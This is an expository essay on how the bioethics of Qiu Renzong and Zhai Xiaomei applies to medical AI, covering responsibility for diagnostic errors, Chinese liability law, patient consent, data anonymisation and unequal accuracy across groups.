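# Qiu Renzong on ethical issues of artificial intelligence in medicine and healthcare

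## Qiu Renzong, Zhai Xiaomei and their approach to bioethics

Qiu Renzong (邱仁宗, born around 1933) is a Chinese philosopher whom many credit with introducing bioethics, the study of ethical questions in medicine, health care and the life sciences, to China. Qiu has worked with Zhai Xiaomei (翟晓梅) of Peking Union Medical College and other colleagues to apply its methods to new technologies, including animal-to-human transplants, genetic testing and big data.

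Medical AI is software that learns from data and that doctors and health services use in screening, diagnosis, treatment or administration. Some of the ethical questions it raises are old, such as who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis or what exactly a patient agreed to. Others come from how the software works, since even its makers often cannot follow how it got from a scan to an answer. Texts by Qiu or Zhai that are mainly about medical AI are hard to find, but their writings make their general method clear, and both have taken part in wider discussions that covered AI. This is enough to work out how their bioethics would apply to medical AI, as long as one distinguishes what they wrote from what only seems to follow from it.

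Qiu made his career at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing. In 2009 he became the first Chinese winner of UNESCO's Avicenna Prize for Ethics in Science, according to the SciDev.Net news report *Ethics prize goes to Chinese scientist*. UN News reported in *UNESCO honour Chinese professor with award for ethics in science* that he had by then published over 20 books and nearly 280 articles on ethical issues.

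Zhai graduated from Changzhi Medical College and then took a doctorate in philosophy at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, according to a profile in the Indian Journal of Medical Ethics, IJME's *Xiaomei Zhai*. She became a professor at Peking Union Medical College and executive director of its Centre for Bioethics, where Qiu has chaired the academic committee. Another profile, Sunnylands' *Xiaomei Zhai*, also lists her as deputy director of the National Medical Ethics Committee, which makes her part of the ethics review system that she and Qiu criticise. The two wrote a textbook, *生命伦理学导论* (*Introduction to Bioethics*), published by Tsinghua University Press in 2005. Zhai has also written with Lei Ruipeng, a bioethicist now at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. Lei's projects, listed in the university's profile, UESTC's *Lei Ruipeng*, include research on biomedical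 big data and on biobanks, which store human samples along with data about the donors.

### Bioethics as Qiu defines it

In *生命伦理学* ("Bioethics: a new discipline"), a 2004 essay for the Communist Party journal Qiushi, Qiu defined bioethics as the systematic study of the ethical side of the life sciences and health care, including decisions, actions, policies and laws. It uses the theories and methods of ethics and works across disciplines and cultures. Qiu counted clinical care, ethical theory, research, policy and culture as its five levels, so a hospital's purchasing rules or a health ministry's regulations fall within the field as much as a doctor's conduct does.

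He traced the rise of the field to the Hiroshima bomb, the Nuremberg trial of doctors who had experimented on prisoners, and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which made pesticide damage a public issue. He drew much the same lesson from the bomb and the pesticides. Scientists who urged building the bomb wanted to shorten the war and did not foresee the scale of the killing or the genetic damage. Users of organochlorine pesticides saw that the chemicals had low immediate toxicity but overlooked how they build up over time.

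The essay rests on a distinction between what we can do and what we should do. Which disease a patient has and which treatments might help are medical questions, while which treatment to choose and who should choose it are ethical ones. According to Qiu, new technology creates ethical questions in two ways, and he gives an example of each without resolving it. Sometimes technology raises a question nobody had faced before. A genetic test may show that a young woman has a high chance of breast or ovarian cancer, which Qiu puts at 85 per cent. Her doctors must then decide whether to tell her, and whether to advise her to have her breasts and ovaries removed now. At other times technology reopens a question that everyone thought was settled. Doctors had a duty to rescue patients until they died, but ventilators then made it possible to keep a brain-dead body going, to the detriment of other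 patients who might recover.

Qiu rejected the argument that human cloning was defensible because no ban could stop it. He replied that many immoral acts are impossible to stop, and that this is no reason to think them right. The same reply would apply to the claim that AI will enter hospitals whatever anyone thinks of it.

Qiu returned to the definition in 2015, in a much sharper tone, in "Understanding bioethics", an essay in Gong (2015), *应伦星空第一期*, the first newsletter of an applied ethics centre in Beijing. He complained that the Asian bioethics association's definition made the field a stew of philosophical, legal, religious and other problems. He insisted that bioethics is a discipline of its own that sets norms, relies on reasoned argument, aims at practical answers, requires knowledge of the facts, and is secular. He also rejected the idea that the only way forward for Chinese bioethicists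 is to "play the culture card" and derive answers from Confucian texts. One author had cited Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not a vessel as a reason against the organ trade. The word for "vessel" also appears in the word for "organ", but Confucius meant that a gentleman should not settle for being a tool. Qiu added that even if Confucius had condemned organ sales outright, his saying so would not amount to an argument.

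### Two dangers in advanced technology

Before either of these essays, Qiu (2001) had warned in *高新生命技术的伦理问题* ("Ethical issues of advanced life technologies") that globalisation brings a tendency to turn everything into a commodity, and high technology a tendency to treat people as objects. He still thought both were unavoidable and, on the whole, good for China. His example of treating people as objects was the wish to design and manufacture babies. He asked whether a human being can be designed and made as other things are, a question he thought touched the value and dignity of persons.

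The two dangers often occur together, but they are different. A state programme that designed babies free of charge would treat children as products without selling anything. Both dangers have fairly obvious counterparts in medical AI, where patient records can acquire a market price and patients can be treated as mere data. Qiu's examples in the essay, however, came from reproduction and transplantation.

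He also explained that advanced technologies are hard to judge because their effects reach beyond one community or country, and because so many factors are unknown that nobody can confidently apply the usual tools, cost-benefit analysis and risk assessment. His history of animal-to-human transplants includes results that offer little basis for calculation. Of six patients who received chimpanzee kidneys in 1964, five died within days and one lived for nine months.

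### Principles, and a case

When calculation fails, Qiu relies on a set of principles. The 2001 essay lists five: do not harm people, respect them, benefit them, treat them justly, and practise solidarity, by which Qiu means mutual help. The 2004 essay repeats the first four and ends the list with "and so on". Those four closely resemble the principles that the American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard in medical ethics. Qiu adds solidarity, which bears on who gets access to a costly technology.

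Qiu does not treat the principles as axioms. In 2004 he wrote that no single theory solves every problem, just as no single cat catches all the mice in the world. A case he mentions in 2015 illustrates this. A dying patient needs treatment at once. A ministry regulation requires informed consent, the free agreement of someone who knows and understands what matters to the decision, but no one has given it. Someone deduces from the regulation that the doctors may not act, so they stand by while the patient dies.

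Qiu thinks this conclusion is plainly wrong. He gives the case only one sentence, but the method he sets out in the same essay suggests the reasoning. It is a medical fact that treatment might save the patient, and the ethical question is whether to treat without consent. To answer it, one moves back and forth between the rule, the principles behind it and one's judgement of the case, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The rule often stands, but where obeying it would have grave consequences, one may make an exception, follow a different rule or rewrite the old one. Here, following the consent rule would lead to a patient's death, even though the rule exists to protect patients, so the doctors should treat.

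This may leave too much room for exceptions, because Qiu does not say how grave the consequences must be before a doctor can set consent aside. He only asks that whoever wants an exception argue for it and answer the counter-arguments, and he says that a moral intuition is a clue, not an argument. But he was not lax about consent in general. In the same essay he condemned the Golden Rice trial, in which researchers fed genetically modified rice to Chinese children to test it as a source of vitamin A. The researchers had deceived the parents, he wrote, and had tested children before adults. The hospital or institute committee that approved the trial had apparently given little thought to the subjects being children, the food being genetically modified, or a foreign partner standing to gain most of the data. Unlike the dying patient, who would have benefited if doctors had set consent aside,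 the children bore a risk mainly for other people's benefit.

Qiu used the Golden Rice trial to illustrate a wider complaint about the ethics committees that approve, change or refuse research projects. He thought many lacked the basic competence for the work. Some had written hundreds of standard operating procedures and ticked them off one by one. He remarked that if an algorithm could do the job, nobody would need the committee, because one could load the procedures and the research plan into a computer and let it work out the verdict. He meant this as an absurdity. In his view, ethics review is a moral judgement because members have to weigh risks to subjects against benefits to society, and they bring different values and training to the task.

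His evidence is less one-sided than he suggests. He cites the American bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, who reported that committees in the United States differ widely over how risky the same procedure is. This disagreement may show that review takes judgement, but it may equally show that the judgement is unreliable and needs more structure. Emanuel's own remedy was eight fixed benchmarks and better training.

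### How a diagnostic algorithm works

A diagnostic algorithm takes patient data, such as a scan, and returns a likely diagnosis or a risk score. It learns to recognise a tumour from examples rather than from rules written by its programmers. In *AI輔助診斷與研究之倫理議題*, a set of lecture slides on the ethics of AI-assisted diagnosis, Chen gives the standard example of scientists training a program on millions of X-rays, each paired with its diagnosis. The program predicts a diagnosis for each image. The training procedure compares the prediction with the recorded diagnosis and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the next prediction comes closer. After many rounds, the developers test the program on images not used in training. If it does well, a doctor can give it an undiagnosed X-ray and get back, say, an 80 per cent probability of cancer.

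Someone still has to choose the score above which a clinic calls patients back. A cut-off of 10 per cent will miss few cancers but alarm many healthy people, while a cut-off of 60 per cent will miss more cancers and alarm fewer healthy people. In Qiu's terms, calculating the score is a medical question, but choosing the cut-off is an ethical one because it determines who bears which risk.

Analysing images is the best-known use of medical AI, but Tsai and Hu, in *人工智慧醫療應用與倫理準則* (on medical uses of AI and ethical guidelines), also mention diagnosis from electronic health records, health tracking and personalised treatment. They note that the World Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it expects such systems to assist doctors, not replace them.

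*医疗人工智能算法决策的伦理风险及规制策略* (Song and Wang 2024), an article on the ethical risks of medical algorithms, identifies three main features of their decisions, which are that they depend on data, are opaque and are probabilistic. Qiu made a point about drugs in 2015 that bears directly on the third feature. He wrote that if a trial shows a medicine works in 85 per cent of subjects, it does not follow that a particular patient should take it. The trial may have included nobody like this patient, the patient may be among the other 15 per cent, or the patient may not want the drug. All three doubts also apply to a risk score produced by an algorithm.

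An opaque system of this kind is called a black box, meaning that its users cannot follow how it got from the data to its answer. Au (2021), in *人工智能怎样融入医疗*, a column on how AI will fit into medicine, describes black-box algorithms as ones that nobody can fully understand or master. Commercial secrecy can also make a program opaque, but publishing the code would not make a black box understandable, because what the program has learned is stored in a mass of numbers, none of which stands for anything a radiologist would recognise. Yang and Zhou, in *医学人工智能的算法黑箱问题* (on the black-box problem in medical AI), mapped the keywords of 554 papers on the ethics of medical AI and found that transparency was an important link between the clusters on ethical principles, algorithms and medical practice. Black boxes are a problem for a method like Qiu's, which requires reasons at every step, because a doctor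 can use an unexplained score as evidence if its track record is good but cannot examine the reasoning behind it.

### What Qiu and Zhai have written on AI and data

Digital technology enters these writings gradually. Qiu's 2004 essay on bioethics is about medicine and the life sciences, and he mentions computing only when he asks whether people should be allowed to have brain chips that improve memory and speed up thinking. In 2014 Qiu, Huang Wen and Zhai published an article on the ethics of big data technology in general. Qiu's 2015 essay is again about bioethics, with only a passing remark about a computer that replaces an ethics committee. In a 2019 *Nature* piece about science and technology broadly, Lei, Zhai and colleagues called for a reform of ethics governance in China.

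Guo and Liu, who worked at Zhai's college, wrote about medical AI in *Ethical issues in artificial intelligence application in biomedicine* (2020). They discussed the moral status of AI, fairness, and the tension between individual rights and the public interest. The arguments are theirs rather than Zhai's.

Later in 2020, Qiu and Zhai both took part in a forum on research ethics in China after the scientist He Jiankui's gene-editing scandal. Jia (2020) wrote up the forum in *Research ethics* for the National Science Review. AI was one of several fields discussed, and Zeng Yi, an AI researcher, did most of the talking about it. Zhai said that local ethics committees varied too much in competence, so research with medium or high risk should go to a provincial, municipal or ministerial committee for approval. Qiu asked for "ethical thinking ahead", which means working out the ethics of an emerging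 technology, and rules based on it, before the technology develops further.

He also complained that his fellow Chinese ethicists had not sufficiently examined the ethical issues in AI practice, and that very few of them attended international conferences on the subject. Echoing a saying of Mao's, he reminded them that those who have not investigated have no right to speak.

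## Diagnostic algorithms and responsibility for errors

If a diagnostic algorithm misses a tumour and treatment starts a year late, the question "Who is responsible?" can mean four things. A person or thing *causes* a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. A person is *morally responsible* if it is fair to blame them, which normally requires that they could have acted otherwise and knew, or should have known, what might follow. A person is *accountable* if they have to explain what happened and try to put it right, as a hospital director may have to after a junior doctor's mistake. A person or organisation is *legally liable* if a court can make them pay compensation.

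Blame, accountability and liability for an error can fall on different parties. A nurse who injects a drug from a contaminated batch causes the patient's injury, but nobody would blame her if she had no way of detecting the contamination. The hospital still has to investigate, and the manufacturer may have to pay compensation. An algorithm can cause harm just as the drug can, so the dispute is about these three kinds of responsibility.

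### Whether an algorithm can be a moral agent

A moral agent is a being that can act for reasons and answer for what it does. Neither Qiu nor Zhai seems to have published a view on whether an algorithm can be one, whether it may replace a doctor's judgement, or who answers for its wrong diagnoses. Other writers have, and many conclude that people must answer. Their argument needs three premises:

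1. Only a moral agent can be morally responsible for a harm.
2. Present AI systems are not moral agents.
3. Somebody must answer for the harm that a wrong diagnosis does.

The third premise often goes unstated. Without it, we can conclude only that the algorithm is not responsible, and perhaps nobody is, as when lightning starts a fire.

Qiu does not defend any of the three in these terms, though his writings fit the third best. In the Golden Rice case he criticised the researchers as well as the committee, so he did not think the committee's approval excused them. His joke about a computer replacing an ethics committee concerns whether a machine can weigh values, which does not settle whether he would also accept the second premise, since that is about whether anyone could blame a machine.

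Writers who do defend the first two premises give different reasons. Zhang Jie (2025), in *医疗人工智能应用的道德责任困境与化解* (on moral responsibility for medical AI), starts from the traditional view that responsibility requires enough control over an action and enough understanding of its consequences, which only humans have. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, rely on autonomy and sentience, the capacity to feel. Yang and Zhou say the mainstream view rests on AI's lack of free will.

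The reason for not holding a program responsible matters more as these systems improve. A program may eventually predict the consequences of a missed diagnosis better than most doctors do, and understanding will then no longer clearly distinguish programs from doctors. Lack of sentience may be a stronger reason, since there seems little point in blaming something that cannot feel guilt or mind a punishment, but there is no agreed test for sentience.

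The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow defended a similar position in April 2021, at an online seminar of the Chinese University of Hong Kong's bioethics centre. Au, who directs the centre, reported the talk in his column. Sparrow asked whether a system that does a doctor's diagnostic work and keeps improving its own algorithm might count to some degree as a moral agent, so that others would deserve less blame for its mistakes. He answered that it cannot, and that it should not even if the idea made sense, because this would give developers and users an excuse. He insisted that they may not use the black box to avoid responsibility. Two commentators, Daniel Tigard from Munich and Tsai Fu-chang from Taiwan, questioned him closely, and Au noted that the argument was open to dispute.

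### Replacing the doctor's judgement

Most Chinese writers who discuss the matter want doctors to keep the final decision. Song and Wang argue that doctors should decide, using algorithms as an aid. *How public discourse on medical AI shapes governance expectations*, a 2025 study of posts on the social network Weibo, found that the public also wants doctors to have the final say, mainly because people think machines lack empathy and moral judgement.

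Deng Liqiang (2025), writing in the newspaper Jiankang Bao, gave more practical reasons. Doctors learn under supervision, examine patients by looking, touching, tapping and listening, and take account of what a patient needs and can afford. These are good reasons for having a doctor in a consultation, but they apply less well to reading a scan, which a radiologist often does without meeting the patient.

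Liu Tao (2019) disagreed with the majority in *也談人工智能診斷技術的倫理問題* (on the ethics of AI diagnosis). He assumed that AI is less intelligent than doctors, an assumption that has not held up well, but he saw no reason it should not replace a doctor's diagnosis if it is quick and efficient and respects the patient as a subject. This is compatible with Qiu's distinction between medical and ethical questions, since an algorithm might make the diagnosis while choosing a treatment would still require someone who can weigh the patient's values.

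It is not clear that a doctor who has the final say should take all the blame. City News Service's *Doctor expounds on principle of AI enabled diagnosis and risks* reports that a Dr Zhang wants the law to hold doctors fully accountable, partly to stop them from evading responsibility. Such a rule would be clear, and patients would know whom to ask. But Liu Ruishuang's *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨* (2025), on how AI affects the rules of liability for medical harm, describes settings where medical staff approve a result as a formality and the AI in effect decides.

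*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2025) surveys the hopes and fears about medical AI, including the risks of too much trust in machines and the loss of professional skills. These two risks make each other worse. A radiologist who seldom reads scans unaided gets less practice at noticing when the program is wrong, and it may be unfair to blame her for errors she is no longer equipped to catch.

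### The responsibility gap

Medical AI appears to produce responsibility gaps, which are harms for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility. The doctor cannot check the reasoning of a black box. The developer understands the program's design but never saw the patient and could not have predicted the error. The hospital bought a product that had passed its tests. Each helped to cause the harm, yet each seems to lack either the control or the understanding that blame requires. This is an objection to the premise that somebody must answer for the harm, since wanting someone to answer does not make anyone blameworthy.

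The usual reply is to divide the duties among the developer, the hospital and the doctor. The developer must train the program on suitable data, test it on patients like those it will be used for, and disclose where it performs badly. The hospital must check that it works locally, set the cut-off score and give staff enough time to disagree with it. The doctor must use it for its intended purpose and compare its output with everything else known about the patient. None of this requires anyone to understand how the program reaches its output. Doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood, and they were still at fault if they ignored the evidence on dosage. Verdicchio and Perin similarly analyse human responsibility as meaningful control and due diligence.

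*評論〈人工智能醫學應用的前景與風險〉一文中“責任歸咎”的疑慮與可能的因應*, a reply to Sparrow and Hatherley, extends this approach to a future "Dr. Super AI" that reasons better than most human doctors. It proposes sorting the AI's mistakes by type and identifying who is responsible for each. This should work at least until such machines develop human emotions and moral awareness.

Dividing duties closes much of the gap, but the program may still miss a tumour even when everyone has done their part properly. Ordinary medicine also involves many harms for which nobody is to blame. The more serious practical problem is that the parties may not agree on who had which duty. In an American survey that Yang and Zhou cite, 66.0% of the public and 57.3% of doctors would hold the doctor responsible for an error involving AI, while 32.9% of the public and 43.8% of doctors would hold the AI's vendor responsible. Respondents could name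 more than one party.

Chinese doctors also worry about unclear accountability. In *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 600 of them across 19 provinces in 2024 and found it among their greatest concerns, along with data privacy and loss of patients' trust. Doctors with special training in AI, and those whose hospitals had a procedure for the ethics review of AI, saw unclear liability as more of a risk than other doctors did. Training may make doctors notice a real problem, but the survey cannot confirm this because the researchers questioned each doctor only once and recruited partly through WeChat groups and word of mouth.

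One way around the disagreement is to compensate patients without determining who was at fault. Au discusses a version of this idea proposed in an article by the law professor Cameron Stewart and two colleagues, in which a tax on the use of AI would pay for a compensation fund. Au, who once managed clinical risk for Hong Kong's Hospital Authority, has reservations. Hospitals review accidents to learn from them as well as to assign blame, and compensating patients without investigating causes would mean accepting the black box as unavoidable. It could also encourage carelessness, since someone else would pay. His objection shows why it helps to separate accountability from liability. A fund could pay the patient promptly while a separate rule still required the hospital and developer to find out what went wrong.

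### Fault and liability in Chinese law

Under Chinese law, a hospital is generally liable for medical harm if it or its staff were at fault, and the patient normally has to prove the fault. In some situations, such as when a hospital tampers with medical records, the law presumes fault. Liability for defective products does not require fault.

Liu Ruishuang thinks these rules still work when the algorithm is a limited aid under effective human supervision, because its output then counts as part of the hospital's own treatment. They work less well when a system acts more autonomously. A patient who sues over a missed tumour has to show that the hospital used the AI wrongly or that the AI itself was faulty, but she cannot inspect a black box. The judge also has little basis for a decision, because Chinese law sets no standard for how good a medical AI must be or how much a doctor must know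 about it.

Causation is a further obstacle. Chinese courts generally ask first whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. They then ask whether the law should attribute the harm to the defendant, which depends largely on how foreseeable the harm was and how serious the fault was. The patient may succeed on the first point but fail on the second because the hospital could not have foreseen the error, and she then bears the loss herself. Making the hospital pay anyway would hold it liable without fault, which Liu considers unfair and likely to discourage the use of AI.

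Qiu proposes that legislators give the operators of medical AI, including its designers, providers and users, explicit duties to manage risk. Legislators should also set a "reasonable AI" standard, which a system could meet without being perfect. It would have to do better than the other methods of its time at an acceptable cost and show no obvious risk of getting out of control. When a patient was harmed, the law would presume that the operator was at fault unless the operator proved that it had met its duties and the standard.

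This is a sensible change, mainly because it puts the burden on the people who hold the records. Like the patient, a hospital cannot see inside the black box, but it can produce its test results, training logs and staffing rules. The proposal still leaves patients without compensation when the system harms them even though the operator did everything right. For extreme cases, in which an AI departs from its purpose in ways nobody could foresee or control, Liu suggests looking at New Zealand's no-fault accident scheme and the American fund for vaccine injuries.

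Liu's case against treating medical AI as an ordinary product is weaker. He argues that a product's risks are fixed once it goes on sale, while an autonomous system's are not. But many diagnostic algorithms stop learning before they reach the clinic, so comparing them to a defective scanner seems fair. Liu also accepts that product liability may suit less autonomous systems whose risks are foreseeable.

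Some lawyers would make the AI itself liable. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, write that the European Union has given intelligent devices the status of "electronic persons", but the text they cite was a draft report and the proposal never became law. *A review on legal issues of medical robots* describes a cautious approach in China, where the judicial view is that medical robots are tools. Liu thinks it is worth considering a limited legal personality for AI, with the power to own assets and be a party to lawsuits. This status would not make the AI a moral agent, just as a company can owe damages without having feelings. However, an AI could pay only from assets that a person or company had given it, so the law would still have to decide who funds it.

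### A missed breast cancer

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026, shows how responsibility might be divided in practice. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the examinations, and two read those with the highest scores. Screening found 73.8% of cancers in the ordinary group and 80.5% in the AI group, and the AI group did not have more false alarms.

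Of every 1,000 cancers, screening missed about 262 without AI and 195 with it, counting as missed any cancer found between two screenings. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of AI, because finding more cancers at screening also raises the total used to calculate these rates. In groups of equal size, the number of cancers found between screenings was only 12% lower with AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI support helps screening find more cancers, but weaker evidence that it reduces the number missed.

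In the ordinary arrangement, with two readers, it is fairly clear who is responsible for a missed tumour. If a competent radiologist would have seen it, the readers are at fault, and under Chinese law their hospital would pay. If the tumour did not show on the image, nobody is to blame, though the screening service still owes the woman an explanation.

When AI is used, responsibility for a missed tumour depends on how it was missed. If the program marked the tumour and the radiologist dismissed it, she has to justify her decision. If the program often gives low scores to a certain kind of tumour, and the developer failed to test for this or to disclose it, the developer is at fault. The hardest case is a visible tumour that the program gave a low score and a single radiologist overlooked. She made a mistake, but the screening service had chosen an arrangement without a second reader. The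 service can defend that choice by pointing to the overall results, but it still has to account for it to the woman whose cancer a second radiologist might have found.

Hospitals that don't use AI may eventually be held responsible for errors too. Au cites an observation by Stewart and his colleagues that, if AI reliably reduces human error, the standard of care that courts expect of doctors will come to include its use. A hospital that still relied on two radiologists without AI could then be at fault for missing a cancer that the program would have marked.

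## Patient data, consent and fair access

Qiu and Zhai came closest to the ethics of patient data in *大数据技术的伦理问题* ("Ethical issues of big data technology"), a 2014 article written with Huang Wen for the journal Science and Society. Chen Yi (2023), in *EU Big Data Ethics Governance Practices and Implications for China*, lists the article's concerns as digital identity, personal privacy, access to data, data security and the digital divide between people who can use digital technology and those who cannot. Chen does not list consent or ownership, and neither Qiu nor Zhai seems to have later applied the article to medical AI.

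A hospital that trains an algorithm on its patient records has to decide who may see them and how to keep them safe. An insurer may judge a patient by her digital identity, the person she appears to be from her records. The algorithm may also help people who live near a large hospital more than it helps villagers.

Ownership of patient data is a harder question. In 2016 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the European Union, studied the ethics of big data. Chen reports that it found competing claims among individuals, the companies that collect their data and the companies that analyse it, with no practical legal solution. But deciding who owns a record would leave most other questions open. A hospital could own a scan and still owe the patient confidentiality, and if the patient owned it, she could still sell it to someone who would misuse it. It seems more useful to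 ask who may use the records, for what, and who gains. Qiu raised the question of who gains when discussing the foreign partner in the Golden Rice trial.

A hospital may need a patient's consent to use an algorithm in her care. It may also need her consent for secondary use of her data, which means using them for a purpose other than the care for which it collected them, such as training an algorithm. A woman may be glad to have a program check her mammogram but object to a company training its next product on the image. Refusing secondary use does not change her treatment, but refusing the program might mean that nobody notices a tumour.

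### Consent to secondary use

Under specific consent, researchers ask each patient's permission for each project. Patients know what they are agreeing to, but a developer who wants 200,000 old scans will find that many of the patients have moved or died. Those who reply may also differ from those who don't. If fewer rural patients reply, the algorithm will be trained on fewer of their scans.

Under broad consent, a patient agrees once to a range of future uses, within stated limits and under oversight. This costs much less, but nobody can tell her today what developers will want to do with her scan in ten years, so in effect she agrees to trust an institution's later decisions. Under an opt-out system, the hospital uses the records unless the patient objects. This brings in the most data, but a patient who says nothing may never have seen the notice. *《涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法》对健康信息数据相关研究的新要求及审查要点*,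 an article on China's ethics review rules for health data, therefore advises committees to check that patients can opt out in practice.

For research on ordinary scans, broad consent with an easy way to opt out later seems the best of these options. Specific consent would add little protection and might skew the data. The case for specific consent is stronger when the records are psychiatric or genetic, or when a hospital plans to sell them, because more patients would have reasons to refuse.

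In August 2026, China issued national guidelines on AI research with medical images. According to Science and Technology Daily's *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* (2026), the guidelines make informed consent central to ethics review but also specify when researchers may proceed without it. They require a way for people to withdraw their authorisation, and require researchers to remove identifying details so that nobody can re-identify a person or restore the original information.

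### Removing names and withdrawing data

That standard requires much more than deleting names. Suppose a hospital shares nameless records that still include each patient's age, home county and date of operation. A neighbour who knows that a 53-year-old woman from the county had surgery on 4 March can probably find her entry and read everything else in it, perhaps including an HIV test. Chen writes that the European committee also concluded that anyone who combines several sets of data can still identify some individuals after the obvious identifiers are removed. Images can identify people too, since a head scan may capture enough of the face for software to reconstruct it.

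Researchers can remove more details, but they lose information each time. If they delete the home county, they can no longer check whether the algorithm works as well for rural patients as for urban ones. Thorough removal also makes withdrawal harder, because researchers cannot delete a patient's record if they can no longer tell which one is hers. The two requirements in the Chinese guidelines are compatible only if patients withdraw before their records become unidentifiable, or if someone trustworthy keeps a key linking people to records, in which case the records are not fully anonymous.

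Deleting a patient's record after developers have trained a model on it does not remove the record's influence on the model. A scan, for example, slightly changes many of the model's internal numbers, and no single part of the model contains it. The only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it, which is expensive if patients withdraw every week. Developers can cut the cost by training separate parts of a system on separate batches of records, so that they have to retrain only one part. Quicker methods adjust the finished model, but it is difficult to prove that they remove all of the record's influence.

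A more ordinary problem is that copies of data can remain after a patient withdraws consent. Chen notes that a company's deletion of someone's data at her request does not affect data it has already sold. Researchers with permission to use health records may also keep them on their own computers permanently. Consent forms should therefore state that withdrawal will stop new uses of a patient's records but may not undo old ones.

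### Consent to AI in one's own care

Chinese law already regulates what doctors must tell patients. Chi Zhang (2026), in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, traces this duty from a 1994 regulation that required both the patient and a relative to consent to surgery, and the relative to sign, but did not expressly require an explanation. Because the relative had to sign, doctors gave explanations mainly to the family. A 2009 law required doctors to explain risks and alternatives and to get written consent. The Civil Code of 2020 instead requires "explicit" consent, which makes the signature less important than whether the patient really agreed.

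Under the Civil Code, doctors must always explain the patient's condition and the medical measures they are taking. They need explicit consent only for surgery and for "special" examinations and treatments, which include those that are risky, experimental or very expensive for the patient. On this reading, a doctor who uses an established program to help read a routine X-ray would normally have to explain the X-ray and its result but would not need separate consent for the program. The doctor would need explicit consent to use an experimental algorithm.

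To decide how much a doctor must explain, Zhang recommends an Australian test, the Rogers standard, which covers both what an average patient would want to know and what the particular patient cares about. A hospital can be liable for failing to disclose a risk even if the treatment was competent. In one Chinese case, a patient's eyelid drooped after surgeons removed a fatty lump in 1999. The operation met medical standards, but the court held that the hospital should have warned of the complication, because the patient had lost the chance to decline the surgery.

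A similar test would help with AI. In the Swedish mammography trial, most women in the AI group had one radiologist read their scans instead of two. Some women would want to know about that change even if it finds more cancers overall, but few would want to know how many layers the program has.

Zhang thinks AI considerably widens doctors' duty to inform patients. Doctors would have to explain which data or factors led to the program's recommendation, and why they followed or rejected it. If the program is a black box, they often cannot explain what led to the recommendation. Zhang recognises this and also warns of defensive disclosure, in which doctors overwhelm patients with technical detail to protect themselves. Doctors have some reason to worry, since breaches of the duty to inform play a part in 13.72% of Chinese medical disputes, according to research Zhang cites.

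It may be better to ask doctors only for what they can tell a patient without knowing how a program works: that it helped to read her scan, how often it is wrong for people like her, and whether a human also read the scan. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) similarly proposes that doctors who use programs to help them communicate with patients should disclose the tool's role, correct claims it cannot support, and give the patient a clear route to an accountable clinician.

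China's regulators sort medical devices into three classes by risk, but these classes give doctors little guidance on what to tell patients. A surgeon may know that a surgical robot is in the highest class and still not know what to say about it. Zhang proposes four levels based on how much the AI decides by itself and how far it changes the relationship between doctor and patient. The duty to inform and liability would depend on the level. This is a better basis for disclosure than device risk alone, because a patient has more to ask about when a program makes the decision than when it measures a tumour that the radiologist has already found.

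A single tool sometimes needs both kinds of consent. Patients in California have sued Sharp HealthCare, alleging that it used AI to record their conversations with doctors and sent the recordings to an outside company without adequate consent. A patient may agree to let a program write up the doctor's notes without agreeing to let its vendor have the recording. Zhang argues that providers should get separate consent for such uses of data after explaining the purpose and where the data will go.

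### When one person's data reveal facts about others

*Personal Decision and Informed Consent in the Age of Big Data* (2017), an article in the Chinese journal Philosophical Analysis, argues that big data changes consent from a self-regarding act into an other-regarding one, and that people's moral responsibilities change with it. This challenges the assumption behind all of the above that the patient is mainly making a decision about herself.

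Genetics is the clearest example. If the woman in Qiu's 2004 essay who has a high risk of breast cancer gives her genetic data to a research project, she also reveals that her sister, who has not consented, may have the same risk. Algorithms can spread the effect beyond the family. If a developer trains a model on the records of 10,000 consenting people and finds that some pattern of prescriptions predicts depression, an insurer could apply the model to a person who had refused to take part.

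This objection is serious because a person's consent can justify exposing her to a risk, but she cannot accept a risk on behalf of her sister or a stranger. Asking everyone affected would not work either, because nobody could list them all and a single refusal could stop research that would help all the others.

The usual reply is that oversight has to supplement consent. In *智慧医疗背景下个人健康信息的保护策略研究* (2024), a study of how to protect personal information in digital health care, Chen Tangwei and Ren Tianbo conclude that the ordinary consent rules fail in that setting. They propose adjusting the rules and having several parties supervise the data jointly. Chen Yi recommends continuous review, in which data users report regularly and apply again if their plans change. An overseer can also protect people who never signed a consent form by forbidding harmful uses, such as insurers' use of the depression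 model.

But oversight cannot fully replace consent. A committee can judge whether a project's risks are reasonable, but it cannot know whether a particular patient minds a company making money from her records. Respect for persons, one of Qiu's principles, gives her a say even if the project is harmless. The reply also depends on competent committees, and Qiu and Zhai both doubted that China had enough of them.

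### Unequal accuracy

Medical AI can be unfair because it works less well for some groups or because some groups cannot get it. Putting the software in more clinics would fix the second problem but might spread the first.

In a hypothetical example, a model screens 10,000 people who all have the same disease. It detects the disease in 95% of the urban patients, who make up 90% of the group, but in only 80% of the rural patients.

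| Patients | Cases | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 9,000 | 8,550 | 450 | 95% |
| Rural | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,350 | 650 | 93.5% |

A developer who reports only the overall figure of 93.5% hides that the model is four times as likely to miss a rural patient's disease. Rural patients make up a tenth of the cases but almost a third of the missed ones. The overall figure also gives developers the wrong incentive. Detecting one percentage point more of the urban cases helps 90 people, while the same improvement for rural patients helps 10, so a developer who wants a higher overall figure will work on the urban cases.

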